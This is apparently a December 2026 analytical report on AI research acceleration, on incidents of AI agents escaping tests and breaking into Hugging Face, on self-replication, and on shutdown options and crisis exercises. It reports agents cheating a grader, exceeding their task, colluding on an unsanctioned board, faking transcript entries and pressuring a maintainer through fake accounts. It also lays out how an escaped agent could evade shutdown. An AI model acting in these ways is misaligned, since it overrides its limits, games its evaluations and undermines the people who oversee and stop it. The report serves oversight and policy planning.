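If the estimate is right, it is a bigger change than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who had no part in the investigation, works through the arithmetic. Models improve through better methods and through more chips. Suppose each normally supplies half the progress. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and chips for experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula in which the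 two matter equally:

speed of finding better methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same chips, tripling research speed takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine, and she raises her guess to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Such reports deserve some caution, and the AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

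Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimate that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts this feedback loop five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The 1.7 is a larger speed-up than the scenario's 1.9 because the 1.9 covers only software research. Lifland and colleagues' own forecasting model had given a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. But METR's report was the biggest reason they revised their forecast, so an official should not count the report and the revised forecast as two pieces of evidence.

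Direct tests of AI's research ability seem to conflict. In August the AI Futures Project shared preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the skill of judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. But METR's staff did not find the tests that models designed for them useful, and Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

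Both results can be true because the tests used different kinds of tasks. P-Zero Research used tasks with verifiable results, which are the kind developers can most easily train models on. METR's tasks were open-ended. A model had to come up with a test that researchers would want to use, and there was no automatic way to check whether it had succeeded.

An AI that is good at judging experiments but weak at open-ended design could plausibly double the pace of research, since people would still supply the ideas and get answers sooner. It is harder to see how such an AI could speed up research fifty times, because people could not supply ideas fast enough and AI would have to produce most of them. The loop has probably begun, but its most dramatic stage requires AI to do well at the open-ended work where METR found it weak.

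### How much warning to expect

The dates in *AI 2027* have slipped less than many people might assume. The scenario has coding fully automated in March 2027. In August the AI Futures Project estimated that this would happen in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. Policymakers who treat such abilities as a problem for the 2030s are assuming slower progress than the recent trend, though they could still be right if AI's judgement keeps lagging.

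The time between that milestone and superintelligence matters more to a planner than either date. It is about nine months in the story, while in early 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimate was about one year and Lifland's was about two. Measured progress does not support a jump within hours or days, since even the fastest-growing measures take months to double.

Officials may not get to use all of that time, because public evidence arrives late. Anthropic's progress sped up from about October 2025, and METR's report came out thirteen months later. Between May and November 2026, METR had no public tasks long enough to measure the best models reliably. Company thresholds are also open to interpretation. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, but Cotra thinks the same evidence shows that it already has.

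If the next delay is as long as the last, a one-year transition could end before any outsider reports that it has started. A planner who relies on published measurements should therefore assume at most a few months of usable warning, and possibly none. A government with direct access to the companies' internal measurements could reasonably plan on closer to a year, with a wide margin either way.

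## Can AI agents escape and spread on their own?

An AI agent has to complete several steps before it can spread across the world, however fast its abilities grow. It must escape its developer's test environment and break into computers elsewhere. It must then copy its own weights onto machines powerful enough to run them, and somebody has to pay for those machines. Defenders can interrupt any of these steps if they notice early enough.

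By December 2026, there was strong evidence that agents can complete the first two steps when their developers have turned safeguards off. The public evidence on copying and payment is weaker and more than a year old. Agents have gone unnoticed for days, though this was partly because people misread the warnings.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The best evidence on escape comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two detailed accounts came out on the same day in August: a technical report from OpenAI, and separate findings from two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

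OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specific flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to have no contact with each other or the internet. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

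| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent in an earlier training run exchanging messages with other agents, and sees agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Security staff trace an alert to agents taking ExploitGym and decide that they need not stop the test |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken over an internal service. They take it offline, make repairs and restart the tests |
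| 8 July | An agent posts the first message on what becomes the main unsanctioned message board, and more than 50 agents join within hours |
| 10 July | An agent finds working login details for Hugging Face and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents extract data from a Hugging Face server before dawn and run their own commands there by the afternoon. About 700 join the attack |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's systems. Many agents stop at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not establish |
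| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents. Activity on the board has already fallen sharply |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the incident |

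About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. During the attack, according to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling parts of several systems in under 13 hours. A scenario in which an agent breaks into a company overnight is therefore realistic.

People took much longer to work out what had happened. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in nine days after the attack began, and by then the victim had gone public. An official who read Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July could not have known which developer to call. The Institute for Security and Technology's 2025 role-play gave players a fast-moving threat and unclear facts, and the real incident had both.

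The crisis had a long lead-up, which a compressed scenario would probably omit. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI missed several signs. OpenAI accepts that some could have prompted an earlier response, and says that in early July its incident-response leaders did not understand the significance of the message board. Extra warning time would not have helped much unless somebody had recognised the warnings.

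### What the agents were after

The agents were apparently trying to pass a test called ExploitGym. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and at least some of those seem impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they worked out how to produce the secret answer to any task.

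The agents could have submitted those answers and received full marks, but they expected a grader to read the record of their work and reject any answer they had reached in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues believe OpenAI used no such check. They conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked, whereas OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions. The two explanations overlap. The investigators had an AI model sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack, and it classed 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts.

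Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". By contrast, Agent-4 in *AI 2027* and Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* have long-term goals of their own and deceive people to protect those goals. The real agents crossed the same kind of boundary for a test score. Their behaviour shows that an agent can escape without wanting to be free, but it is poor evidence that agents want to survive or gain power.

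The agents often wrote in their reasoning, though, that Hugging Face was outside their task, so it would be wrong to call the attack an innocent mistake. One agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part, and another dropped a plan to email a real person after a fellow agent objected. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did, so developers should not count on some agents to report the others.

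The evidence for the dates and numbers is stronger than the evidence for motives. The investigators had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which together cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on it. But they spent only six days at OpenAI and left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them. They also could not question the research model. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, although every fake the investigators found was a small test.

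OpenAI chose the period that the investigators examined, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential information from the published version. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how far the security breach went. The public depends on OpenAI's own account of the warning signs in May and the events after 13 July.

### How well the agents worked together

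*AI 2027* assumes that hundreds of thousands of copies of one model can work almost as one mind. The July incident partly supports this assumption. One agent took charge of several projects and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time.

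The agents also cooperated clumsily. They interfered with one another's work, and one accidentally impersonated another. A different agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied.

OpenAI trains its models to collaborate through an official tool, and believes this teamwork arose partly because they carried the habit over to channels it had not approved. Developers may therefore be able to reduce unapproved cooperation by training models differently, although OpenAI has not yet shown that this works.

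### Leaving the test environment

Two other organisations disclosed incidents in 2026 in which agents acted outside a test. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these already had an internet connection.

Between 25 and 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran 122 tests of seven models on simulated company networks, with internet access deliberately left on. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those tests. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected users, was responsible for nine of the ten. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model was tested 43 times and took unsanctioned actions in nine of those tests, all with its cyber safeguards off.

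In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that this caused no real-world harm, and that it has since tightened its test environment and monitoring.

Anthropic found four incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude's usual cyber safeguards were also off. Anthropic then searched a large collection of past transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. The search found no other cases as severe.

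Only OpenAI's agents clearly broke through barriers meant to keep them off the internet. The other incidents are just as useful to planners because an incorrect setting can expose outsiders to a dangerous agent as surely as an escape can, though scenario writers tend to prefer escapes.

An agent's statement that it believed it was in a simulation is weak evidence that it would behave well outside one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's test in a simulation to check the defence that the models thought everything around them was part of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its human targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also attacked frequently in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models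 from other companies.

The missing safeguards are a stronger reason for caution in interpreting these incidents. In later experiments, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software used in its public products could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The result is preliminary and comes from the company whose agents caused the incident, but it suggests that ordinary customers are much less likely to see this behaviour.

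The difference between these tests and public products is less reassuring about the scenarios, whose models are not the ones ordinary customers use. Agent-4 is an unreleased model inside its developer's data centre, and so was the main model in the July incident. Developers turn safeguards off to find out what a new model can do, so a fictional escape would begin in conditions close to those of the tests.

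### Breaking into other computers

At Hugging Face, agents ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The incident is more persuasive than a laboratory exercise because it happened at a real company with real defenders. But hundreds of agents took part and shared their discoveries, so it is weak evidence of what one agent could do alone.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute built in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Designers of such tests often plant a weakness for the model to find, but AISI planted none in this one and gave it stronger security than the institute's earlier test network had. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both OpenAI models, compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

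In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model made 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Thesis9 lists the main limits of the test: the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A security team might have noticed an intruder within five hours and cut it off.

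Models are nonetheless improving quickly. In April 2026, AISI announced that a model had for the first time completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Less than eight months later, two models had completed a much harder simulation. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to reassess their resilience now.

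AI agents may still be unable to break into some targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but none of the targets it exploited was fully hardened. However, Astra did well enough in OpenAI's preliminary tests that the company could not rule out its highest risk level, "Critical". A model reaches that level if it can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

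The two assessments are compatible, because Irregular did not see such attacks succeed and OpenAI was not confident that they would always fail. Together with Zero Energy, they support a scenario in which an unrestricted agent breaks into many ordinary companies. A scenario in which it takes over every power station or military network it chooses would need more evidence.

### Copying itself

An AI agent can break into a server without moving its model there. During the July attack, the models issuing the commands ran on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI reported the theft of logins, data and code, but did not report any agent copying its own weights.

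The size of a large model's weights also makes them harder to steal. One of the private files that the agents took was 731 megabytes. Sable's weights, at eight terabytes, would be about 11,000 times as large. An agent might still move such a file in pieces, but the transfer would take longer and create more traffic, giving defenders more chance to notice it.

*RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests from AISI, divides self-replication into obtaining resources, stealing the model's weights, setting up a copy on new computers, and keeping that copy running for a long time. The researchers tested five leading models on 86 tasks covering these four areas. The models could steal weights when security was simple and could write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to set up copies that would keep running reliably. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible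 threat of self-replication but were improving fast.

The tests are better at ruling out self-replication than at proving it possible. AISI tested each task separately in a closed environment, often with simulated versions of outside services. A model that fails these tasks probably cannot self-replicate, but passing them all doesn't prove that it could complete them in order, on real systems, without making a mistake that gets it detected.

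AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives newer results from the third quarter of 2025. Several of the necessary abilities had improved, but only in controlled, simplified environments. Those results predate the models in the 2026 incidents, and later results do not seem to be public. The newer models are much better at breaking into networks, so they are probably also better at stealing weights. The 2025 results therefore do not prove that current models cannot copy themselves.

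No one has to steal the weights of an agent that runs on a model anyone can download. The Centre for Future Generations relies on this in "Decentralised mayhem", where criminals do the copying. Such an agent would still need computers and a way to keep its copies running.

### Finding and paying for computers

A scenario can easily leave out the cost of computing. The fictional AI Sable gets its chips through theft or blackmail. A real agent would have to find a supplier, pass the supplier's checks and keep paying, or use someone else's equipment without permission.

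The models in *RepliBench* could rent machines from cloud providers, but they had trouble passing the checks that companies use to confirm customers' identities. These checks are useful to defenders because they are outside the AI developer's systems and work even if the developer has noticed nothing. It is uncertain how well they work against current models. An agent that can create fake accounts to mislead a software maintainer, as Mythos 5 did, may also be better at deceiving a cloud company than the models in *RepliBench* were.

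The July agents ran commands and moved files on other people's computers, including a cloud customer's rented workspace and Hugging Face's servers, without paying to use them. Running a large AI model is much more demanding. Each copy needs many specialised chips for as long as it is active, and the chips' owner would have reason to ask why they were busy. OpenAI's account includes no attempt to run a model on the captured machines.

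The evidence therefore falls well short of the scenario. The incident supports the premise that agents can take over other people's computers for a few days, but it doesn't show whether they could obtain enough suitable computers to run themselves, or earn the money to rent them.

### Staying hidden

The agents have a mixed record of avoiding attention. Hugging Face locked them out about two days after they began running commands on its servers. AISI's security team spotted unusual data transfers on 28 July, the fourth day of AISI's tests, according to its *Incident Report*. OpenAI was much slower, even though the agents were using its own equipment.

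The agents' skill does not fully explain OpenAI's delay. The company's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, and staff correctly traced it to ExploitGym but decided to let the test continue. In the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined, agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks but very rarely about hiding from people. The investigators add that they might have missed more careful deception.

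The agents also left material behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found some of it and used it to regain administrator access inside the company, even though no single agent had stayed hidden the whole time. A clean-up that removes every active agent can therefore fail if responders overlook what the agents have stored.

Newer models may not be much better at hiding. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for finding and exploiting software weaknesses rose more, from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra. Zero Energy had no security team to hide from, so AISI's success rate doesn't measure this skill. The months of undetected theft and sabotage in the Sable story go well beyond anything in these tests and incidents.

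### How the premise holds up at each step

| Step | Verdict in December 2026 | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the test environment | Supported by a real case with safeguards reduced | How often it would happen with full safeguards |
| Breaking into other computers | Well supported for many ordinary networks | Whether agents can defeat fully hardened targets or an alert security team |
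| Copying itself | Plausible, because older models could do some of the parts | Whether a current model can complete the whole process |
| Finding and paying for computers | Weakly supported, since agents have used other people's machines only for smaller jobs | Whether current models can pass identity checks or obtain enough chips |
| Staying hidden | Supported for days, with help from human mistakes | Whether an agent could avoid detection for months |

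In *AI 2027*, the safety team first worries about Agent-2 spreading on its own in January 2027. Real agents were breaking into a company's servers six months earlier. The public evidence on whether agents can install copies of themselves is too old to show whether real agents are ahead of the scenario or behind it. AISI could reduce this uncertainty by testing a current model on the whole sequence, from breaking into servers to installing copies of itself, in a sealed environment while a security team tries to catch it.

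## Could an escaped AI agent be stopped?

Whether anyone can stop an escaped AI agent depends mainly on whose computers run its model. Experts who seem to contradict each other often have different computers in mind. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports two such views. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, told CBS News that people could not unplug a leading model after its release, because it would copy itself to thousands of other machines. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, sees "zero chance" of Anthropic's best models doing this. He says they need what are in effect supercomputers, which exist almost only in data centres.

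Tait is right about the hardware, but data centres rent machines to strangers, so a stolen model could in principle run in one under a false name. Coxon assumes that the model can be copied and that somewhere can be found to run it, but these are the steps with the weakest public evidence.

A kill switch is any means of quickly halting a system that is causing harm. Some members of Congress have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would require AI companies to build them. But *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that the organisation able to shut a system down may not be its developer. Before ordering a shutdown, officials would need to know where the incident is coming from, which effective measure would do the least damage, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked.

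### On the developer's computers

A developer can stop its own agent by ending the program, cutting its network connection or turning off the chips, but it first has to notice that something is wrong and work out which of its many agents are responsible. In July 2026 the models that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, so OpenAI could have stopped the attack at its source if it had known. Hugging Face did notice, but it could only lock the agents out of its own systems.

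METR studied this case in early 2026 with help from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?* reports that METR found agents could secretly start small "rogue deployments", working inside the company without permission, but that these would probably not survive a thorough investigation. The finding predates the models that defeated AISI's Zero Energy network, so it may no longer hold.

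Governments can order a developer to restrict access to its models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Such an order cuts off customers but does not delete the weights. It also does not necessarily stop copies that a company runs for its own tests, such as the July agents.

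Shutdown can still fail here if the warning comes too late, the company decides to keep using the AI, or the AI has gained control of the off switch. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4, and Agent-5 later takes over the company's computers.

### On rented cloud machines

Suppose an agent has stolen its own weights and rented chips from a cloud company under a false identity. The developer can no longer switch it off, but the cloud company can suspend the account or disconnect the machines.

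The difficulty is finding the cloud account the agent is using. A customer running a large AI model looks ordinary to the cloud company. The developer may know that its weights are missing but not where they went. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that if an agent escapes without its developer's knowledge, stopping it may take broader shutdowns and more coordination than stopping a criminal who misuses a commercial model.

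The agent also has to keep paying for the machines it runs on, so a bank or cryptocurrency exchange could stop it by freezing its money. More copies could earn more, but they would need more chips and would be easier to find. An agent trying to survive would probably do best to rent a few machines from each of many companies, including some in countries that ignore foreign requests. The authorities would then have to find nearly all the copies at about the same time, because any survivor could start new ones.

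The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should work only with a valid licence, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Whoever issued the licences could then stop a stolen model without the cloud company's help. But an escaped agent could still use chips sold before the scheme began.

### On hijacked machines

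An agent that cannot rent computers might take them over. Criminals already do this with botnets, networks of infected devices they control remotely. In an essay published on 12 September 2026 calling for slower AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of agents could use a botnet to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*).

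Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called Amodei's scenario "not a credible warning", Johnson reports. Martin objected that Amodei had not explained how the agents would break in, how the botnet would survive, or how it would escape the police.

*阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？*, an article in the Chinese technology publication 字母榜 (2026), reports that US, German and Canadian authorities took joint action in March 2026 against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices. Most of the devices were cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers, which can flood a website with traffic but are far too weak to run a leading AI model.

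The model directing such a botnet would therefore have to run elsewhere, on chips whose owner could stop it. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, calls this need for models and computing power "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

Agents could escape that constraint by hijacking powerful chips inside data centres. The owner could take the machines back once they noticed the hijacking, but the agents could return unless the owner also fixed the flaw that let them in. Internet providers and police can block the channel that carries the agents' orders to infected household devices once they have identified it, but this fails if the agents can set up new channels faster than defenders find them.

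Amodei's warning is more plausible if it means widespread disruption rather than control of every network. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. A single faulty update from a cybersecurity company caused damage on that scale in 2024, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world, as Ortutay (2026) recalls in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. Agents that caused similar disruption could do most of the harm before anyone found them, so shutting them down afterwards would do little to limit it.

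### When anyone can download the model

Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Police can arrest a criminal who runs it, and a cloud company can close that person's account, but somebody else can run a copy on another machine. The authorities therefore have to trace and stop each attack separately.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says some attackers switched to open models after running into Claude's safeguards, Sabin reports. They still have to pay for computing, but no developer can watch what they do and cut them off.

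In this case it makes more sense to protect the targets, because a well-secured network resists an attack no matter who is running the model. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* considers the extreme case, in which defenders could stop even a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm. Freely available models would then no longer threaten humanity's survival. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that defenders are far from having that ability.

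### RAND's last-resort options

Some scenarios begin after all these chances have passed. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) describes scenarios in which an AI copies itself across the world's computers and coordinates the copies over the internet. It cites as examples *AI 2027* and *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes published on METR's blog in November 2024.

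Part of that threat has since become real. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, and Wijk was one of the outside investigators. But the models directing the attack stayed on OpenAI's computers. The part of the threat with the least new evidence is replication, which would leave the developer unable to shut the models down.

Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, asks what the United States could do if copies of an escaped agent had already spread worldwide and catastrophe was imminent. He told Vox that people present "wild options" for this situation as if they were viable. His study covers three measures that the US might take alone, at short notice and with global reach. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, although he thinks these would probably be better wherever the targets are known.

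**Nuclear explosions high above the Earth.** These would send out an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

15,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions.

Even then, the pulse might not disable the computers running the AI. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, and data centres may have similar protection. The power grid is more exposed, so the attack could leave people without electricity while some of the AI's computers survived. Other nuclear powers might also take the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

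**Shutting down the internet.** Engineers could try to disable the system that routes data between networks. But the US would need to control nearly all the companies that run the internet's backbone, and most are probably based abroad.

Shutting down the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, might not stop an AI, because it could use those addresses directly. The system looks like an easier target because twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the US. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day.

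Cutting physical connections would be more robust, but there are more than a thousand exchange points where networks meet and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still work. These shutdowns would not delete any copies of the AI, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

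**Using other AI systems.** One type of AI system, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another type, a hunter, would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but nobody has built them. The limits that keep a hunter under human control might make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI, and a hunter without those limits could become a second rogue AI. The hunter's main advantage is that its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have only the machines it could capture.

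Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, so governments should put more effort into prevention and advance joint planning. His argument is persuasive for the situation he describes, but he assumes from the start that the agent has spread, or soon will, and that the danger justifies extreme measures. The argument is therefore not evidence that an agent is unstoppable on the day it escapes.

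### Would defenders stand still?

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that *AI 2027* makes the AI's victory too easy. He objects that the leading AI in the story gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same, even though technology is advanced enough to cure cancer by 2029.

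He tests this on the biological attack that ends the story. He suggests that cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold. Together these would cut it 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5), which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. He makes a similar case for computers. If software developers have AI that is excellent at finding flaws, they can fix their programs before releasing them, and attackers will have much less to exploit.

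Buterin admits that this is speculative and more optimistic than most expert opinion on cybersecurity. His argument also depends on certain conditions, such as that the leading AI does not already control local security forces and that people still want to defend themselves.

The best reply is from Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), who argues in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that those conditions fail in the story. In the race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The systems that people would ask to build their defences are the same ones planning to take over, or are descended from them. These systems could work hard on harmless projects while quietly neglecting any that would stop them. Kokotajlo also fears that a trustworthy AI six months behind the leader would be too far behind to win.

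In the same online discussion, Tom Davidson is less worried about a six-month gap, because an AI takeover would also need physical infrastructure that takes years to build. He adds that human experts could draw up their own list of promising defences and become suspicious if the AI left out a good one. Kokotajlo doubts that a company's staff would agree on what the omission meant.

The disagreement between Buterin and Kokotajlo depends on whether people have an AI they can trust that is nearly as capable as the most dangerous one. If they do, Buterin's objection is strong, and it applies well to the Sable story, in which months of theft and sabotage go unnoticed even though people should have good AI security tools of their own. Without such an AI, Kokotajlo is right that better technology will not help much, because an AI that people can't trust will be designing it.

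Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's post, raised a more practical doubt about such arguments. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before the problem appeared. A defence can be possible without being ready when it is needed. OpenAI's missed warnings in the summer of 2026 support his point.

By that autumn, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems, according to *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (Sabin, 2026). Many of the newly reported attacks relied on stolen passwords and other familiar weaknesses. Organisations can prevent much of this by fixing known flaws, replacing leaked passwords and limiting what each account can do. These measures may not be enough against the newest models, such as those that defeated Zero Energy.

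Companies also need to watch agents doing ordinary work. Sabin describes an agent that was looking for Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s. When it could not access them, it began testing for security flaws.

Ajeya Cotra thinks better test environments will help only for a while. She told Axios that relying on them alone is a "losing battle" because agents will be much more capable in six months (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*). She wants developers to train models that have no tendency to cheat, and common rules that hold every company to the same standard. *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has called for systems whose actions people can always contain. Defenders still lack what both are asking for. Scenario writers would be wrong to assume that defences will stay as they are, but they have little evidence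 that defences are catching up.

### When "unstoppable" is a fair premise

A scenario can't fairly assume that an escaped agent is unstoppable while its model runs on computers whose owner knows about the problem and is willing to turn them off. The July 2026 agents could have been stopped this way throughout the attack. A scenario designer who wants the shutdown to fail at this stage should give a reason, such as a misread alert or a company that refuses to act.

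Policymakers can reasonably assume that nobody can withdraw a downloadable model, though people can still stop each attack that uses it. They can also reasonably assume that the authorities could not remove every copy of an agent that had already spread to many hidden, independent machines. Vermeer's study supports the second assumption, but public evidence does not yet show that a leading model can spread itself that widely.

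An AI can also become unstoppable without leaving its data centre if it controls the people or systems that would switch it off. Agent-5 gains this control by earning trust. No incident so far has come close to this level of control.

A scenario that opens with an unstoppable agent therefore usually leaves out an earlier period when somebody could have stopped it by closing an account or turning off a machine. The main exception is a scenario in which the model was free to download from the start.

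## What do officials do in AI crisis exercises, and how much does the design decide?

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise starts after the easiest chances to stop the AI agents have passed. Players first hear about a deadly cyberattack of unknown origin. A week later in the game, they learn that AI agents caused it and have spread through computer systems around the world. Many players said that an effective response might be nearly impossible by that point. A government reading that result needs to know how much of it came from the players' expertise and how much from the script.

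### How a Day After exercise works

RAND adapted the format from its older Day After method. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and runs the meeting. Players speak for their departments, but Smith and colleagues ask only for light role-play, so players don't have to imitate the actual officials.

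The two-hour session has two turns. In turn 1, an expert briefs the players on a near-future crisis, using intelligence reports and public news. The players discuss what it means for national security, consider courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend a response to the president. In turn 2, the expert describes how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and the players repeat these steps. In some sessions, the players finish by discussing what could have prevented the crisis.

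The designers write turn 2 in advance, so nothing the players decide in turn 1 can change it. A committee that isolates every suspect data centre will still hear a week later that the agents are everywhere. Sessions are easier to compare because every group faces the same second problem, but an early response can never succeed, however good it is.

The prepared courses of action probably influence the results too. Players can suggest their own, but a group with an hour for each turn is likely to start with the options it is given.

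RAND has used the format in hundreds of simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. The scenarios include Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise, Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift.

### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. It is set in late 2025 or early 2026. In turn 1, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power supplies. Other countries report similar attacks. US intelligence cannot say who is responsible.

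By turn 2, a week later, investigators have confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their goals are unknown. Smith and colleagues say they emphasised loss of control because people often describe the risk as very large, although it is unclear what form it would take.

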